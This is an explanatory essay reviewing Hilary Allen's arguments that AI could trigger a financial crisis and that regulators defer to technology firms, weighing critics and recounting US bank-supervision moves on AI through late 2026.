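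A fund with $10 of its own and only $10 borrowed would lose $3 in the same fall, and could return to its original two-to-one leverage by selling $3 of shares. An investor with no debt would not have to sell.

When many funds have to sell an asset at once, they push its price down and hurt everyone else who holds it. This is called a fire sale. If the price drops another 6% before the five-to-one fund can sell, the fund loses its last $2.50 and its lender starts to lose money. Funds may also sell assets unrelated to AI because those are easier to sell, which spreads the fall to other markets.

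Allen then explains how the losses could reach lenders. She cites the analyst Adam Josephson, who put hedge-fund borrowing at a record $6.2 trillion at the end of March 2025, more than 25% higher than a year before. Banks had also lent $1.7 trillion, or 13% of all their loans, to non-bank financial firms, including hedge funds and the brokers that lend to them.

Allen expects crypto to fall along with AI shares, because the two already move together and both depend on stories about technology overturning the old rules. A crash could cause a run on stablecoins, crypto tokens whose issuers promise to keep them worth a dollar. To pay holders who cash out, the issuers would have to withdraw cash from banks or sell Treasuries, the US government bonds that much of the financial system uses as a safe asset. Either could spread the damage well beyond technology investors.

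Some steps in this chain are better supported than others. The arithmetic of forced selling is certain, but the $6.2 trillion covers all hedge-fund borrowing, and funds use much of it to hold Treasuries rather than technology shares. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how much AI stock they would have to sell, though their Treasury holdings make trouble in that market easier to imagine. Lenders also demand collateral and can ask for more when prices fall. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, its banks lost more than $10 billion in total but no wider crisis followed, whereas Allen's scenario requires many such failures at once.

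Allen told Ritholtz in February 2026 that "everything is correlated" when things go horribly wrong. Investments that usually move separately fall together, so holding a mix of them protects a fund less than its managers expected. AI trading software could speed this up if the models at many funds responded to the same fall in AI shares.

### The case that the system would cope

Allen reported in her article that most experts thought that if the AI boom ended badly, it would resemble the end of the dot-com bubble in 2000, when shareholders lost a great deal but the banks survived. According to a well-known paper she cites on the history of bubbles, many share-price bubbles since the Second World War did not lead to financial crises, but such bubbles can do so when borrowed money fuels them.

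The disagreement is therefore largely about debt. If a company pays for a data centre out of its profits and the data centre turns out to be worthless, its shareholders are poorer, but nobody has to sell anything to repay a loan. Allen concedes that the system "may well weather the bursting of the AI bubble", especially if prices fall slowly. She argues against counting on that, which is easier to defend than predicting a crisis.

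Allen was bolder with Ritholtz, telling him that "we're on the brink of a crisis" and that all the warning indicators were flashing red. When he asked whether she meant days or years, she declined to give a timeframe. Not trying to time a crash is sensible, but "on the brink" implies that one is near, and without a date nobody can show that she was wrong.

### Is it a bubble?

A bubble means that prices have risen far above what the assets are likely to earn. *After the AI Crash* (2026) makes the case for an AI bubble by comparing costs with income. Analysts at J.P. Morgan expected $5 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure over five years and estimated that the industry would need $650 billion a year in revenue to justify it. The consultancy Bain estimated the necessary revenue at $2 trillion. In 2025 OpenAI took in $13 billion and Anthropic $4 billion. These two companies are only part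 of the industry, and revenue can grow quickly, but the gap is very large on either estimate.

In November 2026 Krugman discussed the question with the economists Furman and Jared Bernstein. Bernstein called AI "probably a bubble" because of the gap between spending and plausible earnings, but he expected it to raise productivity, perhaps dramatically. Krugman recalled that the internet was very important but that the companies that spent the most on it captured little of the gain. But he saw none of the popular craze for investing that he remembered from the late 1990s.

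Furman could argue either side of whether AI companies were overvalued. Older models are good enough for most purposes and switching is easy, so it may be hard for any AI company to charge high prices. But Furman had called Tesla a bubble in April 2017, and its shares had since risen by about 2,000%. He also noted that even a small chance of one AI company dominating the economy could justify an enormous valuation.

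AI could contribute to a crash even if Allen's doubts about the technology are wrong. In her article's scenario, investors lose faith as they learn of AI's limitations. AI shares could also crash while the models keep improving, if competition pushes prices too low to repay the investment. Low prices would help banks that use AI, but investors who paid for data centres might lose money. Kerbl considers another possibility, that AI advances so fast that layoffs and business failures leave banks with bad loans.

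The Federal Reserve's stability report of November 2025 identified sentiment about AI as an emerging risk, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Fed* (2025). By October 2026, major investors were moving money to guard against a crash, according to *Wall Street Is Getting Very Nervous About AI* (2026), an opinion piece in the left-wing magazine Jacobin. This hedging shows that investors are worried, but it doesn't show that their worry is justified. Hedging also shifts losses to someone else rather than removing them.

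### Borrowing in late 2026

The argument that shareholders would bear most of the losses weakened during 2026. Bernstein said that when he first wrote about the bubble, in October 2025, companies were paying for much of the spending from their own cash flow. A year later he had "the added worry of leverage", because they were borrowing so much more. Krugman agreed that the established technology companies were doing most of the investing and that their cash flow no longer covered it.

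Companies such as Meta and Amazon have large cash flows, as Bernstein noted, but the independent AI labs do not. A lab that borrows therefore has less money to draw on if its revenue is lower than expected.

The extra borrowing brings the boom closer to the debt-funded kind Allen fears, but the effect on banks depends on who lent the money. A pension fund that owns a technology company's bonds can take a loss without having to sell immediately, but a hedge fund that bought the same bonds with borrowed money may have to sell at once. A bank that lent to the hedge fund could then share the loss.

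## What Allen asks of regulators, and the objections

Allen wants financial regulators to doubt the promises made about a new technology and to apply the laws they already have. She wants them to start early, because she thinks a regulator who waits to see how a product turns out may be too late to control it.

### How a delay becomes permanent

In Allen's account, deference often begins with "cognitive capture", in which regulators come to see the world as the industry does, even without being bribed. A bank supervisor who knows little about AI has to learn about it from the firms that sell it. Supervisors may also be in awe of successful technologists and undervalue their own knowledge of how banks fail. So they hold off on intervening and expect engineers to fix whatever goes wrong.

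Meanwhile the product spreads, and customers may take lenient treatment as a sign that it is safe. Some companies plan to grow this way. Allen borrows the term "regulatory entrepreneurship" from the legal scholars Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry, who use it for businesses that depend on changing the law. Uber is the best-known example. Such a company works in a legal grey area or breaks the law, grows until it is "too big to ban", and then asks its users to lobby for it. By then, a regulator who objects has to take a service away from millions of people.

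Political money adds to the pressure. For AI, Allen cites Andreessen Horowitz's December 2023 pledge to fund technology-friendly candidates, in which the firm called itself "non-partisan, one issue voters". To show what the firm might defend, she describes Worldcoin, a start-up it funded and Sam Altman co-founded. Worldcoin scans the eyes of people, many of whom live in developing countries, and pays them in a crypto token that it says may one day provide a basic income. Allen points out that people would need that income partly because of jobs lost to AI, which Altman also develops.

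The pledge shows what the firm wanted but not whether it succeeded. Allen's evidence that such lobbying works comes mainly from crypto, where the House of Representatives passed an industry-backed bill in May 2024. Lobbying on AI failed in at least one big vote. Turner Lee (2025) told a House subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee* that large technology companies had lobbied for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1.

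Regulators can also act after a technology is well established. Automated trading was already widespread in May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Regulators still introduced new circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too fast. Vested interests don't always block new rules, but these rules came only after a crash, and Allen wants regulators to act before one happens.

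### Using AI to lower a bank's capital

Allen's most specific warning about AI and regulation concerns capital requirements, which set the minimum share of a bank's funding that must come from its owners, so that they absorb losses first. Regulators give riskier assets a higher weight and set the requirement as a percentage of the weighted total. If a bank may estimate the risk with its own model, a lower estimate lets its owners put in less money.

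Allen worries that a bank could train a machine learning model on data that leaves out rare, severe losses. For example, a mortgage lender might use only data from 2012 to 2019, when US house prices were rising, and so badly underestimate its losses in a repeat of 2008. This would be regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging a business to escape the cost of a rule while still doing what the rule is meant to govern.

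Suppose a bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and must hold 8% of that, $8 billion, in capital. A model that understates the risk by a fifth reduces the weighted total to $80 billion and the requirement to $6.4 billion. If the bank earns $1 billion a year and holds only the minimum, its owners' return rises from 12.5% to 15.6%, although its loans are just as risky. A $7 billion loss would leave the bank with $1 billion of capital if it had held $8 billion, but would make it insolvent if it had held $6.4 billion.

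US rules limit this trick. Under the system regulators built after the 2008 crisis, the largest banks use their own models for credit risk but must also calculate their capital with standard weights, and the stricter result applies. If the standard weights still give $100 billion, the bank in the example needs $8 billion of capital, whatever result it gets from its own model. In July 2023 regulators proposed to stop using banks' own credit-risk models for capital. They would still have let banks model their trading risk, with permission.

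Allen's warning therefore applies best to trading, which also has safeguards. The post-crisis rules make banks estimate trading losses using data from a year of severe market stress and compare their models' daily forecasts with actual results. A bank whose model is wrong too often must hold more capital. But a daily comparison reveals little about a loss that comes once in thirty years, and the next period of stress may not resemble the year in the data. Capital calculations were still among the main uses of banks' models in 2026, according to American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*.

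Allen calls this a problem of degree, since banks were gaming capital rules long before machine learning. AI makes the gaming harder to detect because outsiders struggle to see how a model reached its estimate. She also fears that banks will press regulators to certify that a particular tool's output satisfies the rules.

Allen prefers simpler capital rules. She cites a 2012 speech by Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England, who said that complexity gives "near-limitless scope for arbitrage". A requirement set as a fixed share of all assets, for instance, leaves no risk model to manipulate. But banks can game simple rules too. If a government bond and a risky loan require the same capital, a bank has a reason to choose the loan, so regulators have reason to keep both simple and risk-based rules.

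### Skepticism and existing law

Allen wants regulators to adopt what she calls "contextually informed skepticism", which means judging claims about a technology by what is known of how finance fails and whom it harms. With an AI lending product, she would have regulators ask what happened to borrowers the last time lenders offered something similar, and whether the product solves the borrowers' problem at all, before assuming it should exist and asking which guardrails it needs.

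Allen would not require firms to prove that a product is riskless before selling it. She accepts that her approach would stop some innovation, and that leniency may make sense where the possible harm is small. She is stricter about finance because she thinks losing money matters much more than losing an email.

She also has a legal reason, which is that no US financial regulator has an express duty to promote innovation. Congress gave the main banking regulators a duty to keep banks safe and sound, and after the 2008 crisis it created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to protect customers. In 2023 some Republicans tried to give the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investments, a duty to promote innovation, but the provision did not become law.

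This is a good answer to anyone who says that regulators must accommodate AI, but it doesn't settle how far they may choose to do so. The SEC also has a duty to promote efficiency, and the CFPB a duty to promote competition, so either could reasonably welcome an AI product that made a service cheaper. Allen replies that regulators too often pursue efficiency and competition at the expense of protection.

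Most of what Allen wants regulators to do requires no new law. She praises Rohit Chopra, then the CFPB's director, for saying there was no "fancy new technology" exception to existing rules. A lender that rejects an applicant, for example, must give specific and accurate reasons even if a complicated model made the decision. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with a student lender over its use of AI and other alleged violations. Turner Lee cites this as an example of a state applying existing protections to AI. Allen thinks Congress will still have to act on some newer problems, including financial privacy.

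### Licences and expertise

Her 2022 book, *Driverless Finance*, went further and proposed that regulators license new financial technology before it reaches the market. According to Vern McKinley's review for the Cato Institute, Allen took the scheme from the law professor Saule Omarova. Each product would have to pass three tests, covering its economic purpose, the institution's capacity to handle it, and its effect on the whole system.

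For example, a company might seek a licence for an AI agent that moves customers' savings to whichever bank pays the most interest. The company could easily defend the agent's economic purpose, since savers would earn more. To show capacity, it would have to prove that it could monitor the agent and switch it off. The system test would be the hardest to pass, because a false rumour about one bank could lead millions of agents to withdraw their customers' savings from that bank in an afternoon. The regulator might therefore approve the agent with a daily limit on transfers. The regulator would also have to decide whether the company needed a new licence each time it updated the underlying model, which could be every few months.

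Someone has to be able to judge such applications. Allen proposed turning the Office of Financial Research, a small agency inside the Treasury, into "a scientific and technological expertise hub". In her later article, she adds that regulators need people who can examine banks' algorithms and training data, but admits that agencies have trouble hiring them.

### What the critics say

McKinley objects that Allen's book relies on what "can", "might" or "could" happen without estimating how likely those events are. One of Allen's examples is Venmo, a payment app whose balances, she says, have no deposit insurance. She imagines bad publicity causing a run on it, and larger apps of the same kind one day threatening the financial system. McKinley would tell customers clearly that their money is uninsured and let them decide.

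Nobody can calculate the probability of a new kind of crisis from past cases, but regulators can work out how much a rule would have to achieve to be worth its cost. If a crisis costs $5 trillion and a licensing scheme costs $1 billion a year, the scheme pays for itself by preventing one crisis in 5,000 years. If it also keeps $49 billion a year of useful products off the market, it has to prevent one every hundred years. McKinley quotes Allen as saying that even partly successful regulation is worth pursuing, but that argument doesn't account for the lost products. McKinley's own remedy, a warning label, helps the customer who reads it but doesn't protect third parties, such as a pension fund hurt by somebody else's fire sale.

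McKinley also doubts the regulators' competence. He says they botched the supervision of the largest banks before 2008, and that the Office of Financial Research achieved little in its first ten years on about $75 million a year. Allen's theory strengthens this objection. If technology companies can capture a regulator that only watches them, they have even more reason to capture one that decides who may enter the market. Established firms could also use a licensing system to keep out new rivals.

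Another critic at the September 2025 House hearing where Turner Lee spoke focused mainly on lost benefits. In *Written Statement of Daniel S. Gorfine*, Gorfine (2025) argued that regulators should compare an AI model with the "highly imperfect" system it would replace, because looking only at the model's risks hides what people lose without it. According to Turner Lee's testimony, almost 50 million American adults have too little credit history for the common scoring models. If a better model could safely lend to some of them, rejecting it would also do harm, though that harm would attract little attention.

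Gorfine used to run the innovation office of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and now advises financial and technology companies, so he has an interest in easier adoption. His comparison is still the right one, and Allen's skepticism is compatible with it, because a regulator can require evidence that a model beats the existing system without requiring perfection.

He also warned that foreign competitors are investing heavily in AI and that the US could waste its lead. That is a better argument against limits on developing AI than against rules for how banks use it. A company that lends to homeowners in Ohio has to follow US lending law wherever its software comes from. Foreign banks face scrutiny too.

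Gorfine and Allen both think most existing law already covers AI, and both want regulators to have more technical skill. They disagree about what regulators should do when they are unsure. Gorfine wants them to wait for actual risks to appear before writing targeted rules. He complained that bank examiners block new technology with vague and endless questions. He was also glad that the SEC had withdrawn a proposed rule on conflicts of interest, which would have covered software that firms had used for years.

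They also differ over industry standards. Gorfine wants regulators to recognise outside standards for AI and offer a "safe harbor", or legal protection, to firms that follow them. This could spare a small bank from guessing what its examiner wants. It also comes close to Allen's fear of banks pressing regulators to certify a tool, especially if the firms that want protection help write the standard.

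### What Washington did

Allen asked in her article whether other officials would follow Chopra's example, since "personnel is policy". In February 2025 the Trump administration ordered staff at the CFPB, which Chopra had led, to stop work. Turner Lee testified in September that the downsized agency had revoked or abandoned its earlier measures on AI. The lending laws remained in force, but enforcing them depends on having enough investigators. States can do some of this enforcement, as Massachusetts did, but a borrower's protection then depends more on where she lives.

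The September hearing also considered a bill from French Hill, the Republican chair of the House Financial Services Committee, to create a regulatory "sandbox" in which firms test products under relaxed rules. Cazarín (2025) wrote in *Sandbox or Quicksand* that banks could ask for exemptions from supervision for new AI projects, which he called a "free pass". He was writing for Americans for Financial Reform, which opposes the bill. Maxine Waters, the committee's top Democrat, complained that the bill had virtually no limits and no requirement to tell the public.

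Allen's article treats such waivers as a way to remove legal obstacles. Turner Lee was less hostile. She thought sandboxes could help firms find and fix bias if regulators monitored them and required disclosure, but she noted that the CFPB had tried them and concluded that they entrenched a single company's advantage.

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced 2011 advice on how banks should test and monitor their models. It leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Allen had warned about this reasoning, which treats a technology's novelty as a reason not to regulate it. The guidance is not binding, and regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

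The Federal Reserve still tells banks to use their ordinary risk management for the tools the guidance omits, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads the guidance the same way. Regulators can also still punish unsafe practices. The guidance does cover older kinds of machine learning, including the sort of risk model in Allen's capital example. It recommends testing a model on data from other periods and having independent experts challenge it, which is sensible protection against a model whose training data includes no crisis. But regulators won't criticize a bank just for ignoring this advice.

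*Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said the agencies would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including the kinds they had left out.

By autumn, supervisors were paying closer attention to banks' use of AI. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, had published questions and risk tiers for AI inspections. The OCC supervises most of the very largest banks. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators were questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether they used Chinese technology and could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of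 England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

These reports count against any claim that regulators were simply deferring to the industry. But the worries that Anand and colleagues describe are mostly about cyberattacks and rogue agents, and hardly any are about harm to borrowers and customers. Regulators' concern about dependence on outside technology companies does match one of Allen's warnings.

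In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for the generative tools and agents that the April guidance had left out. It suggests stricter controls where a failure would do more damage, however simple the technology. A basic program that can make payments may therefore need closer supervision than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. That is close to Allen's view that people should check AI most carefully where the stakes are high. The framework also covers human oversight, testing, outside suppliers and recovery from failures.

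The OCC's language is much less skeptical. Following a presidential order, it now calls AI "Super Intelligence" and defines the term to include the technology's "promise" and "potential". It also says it supports "reasonable adoption", in line with the order. Congress has still not given the agency an express duty to promote innovation, so Allen's legal point stands, but a president can evidently push a regulator toward promoting innovation without such a duty.

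The OCC's framework gives examiners questions to ask but does not set new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise a bank, because they could delay the supervision of AI.
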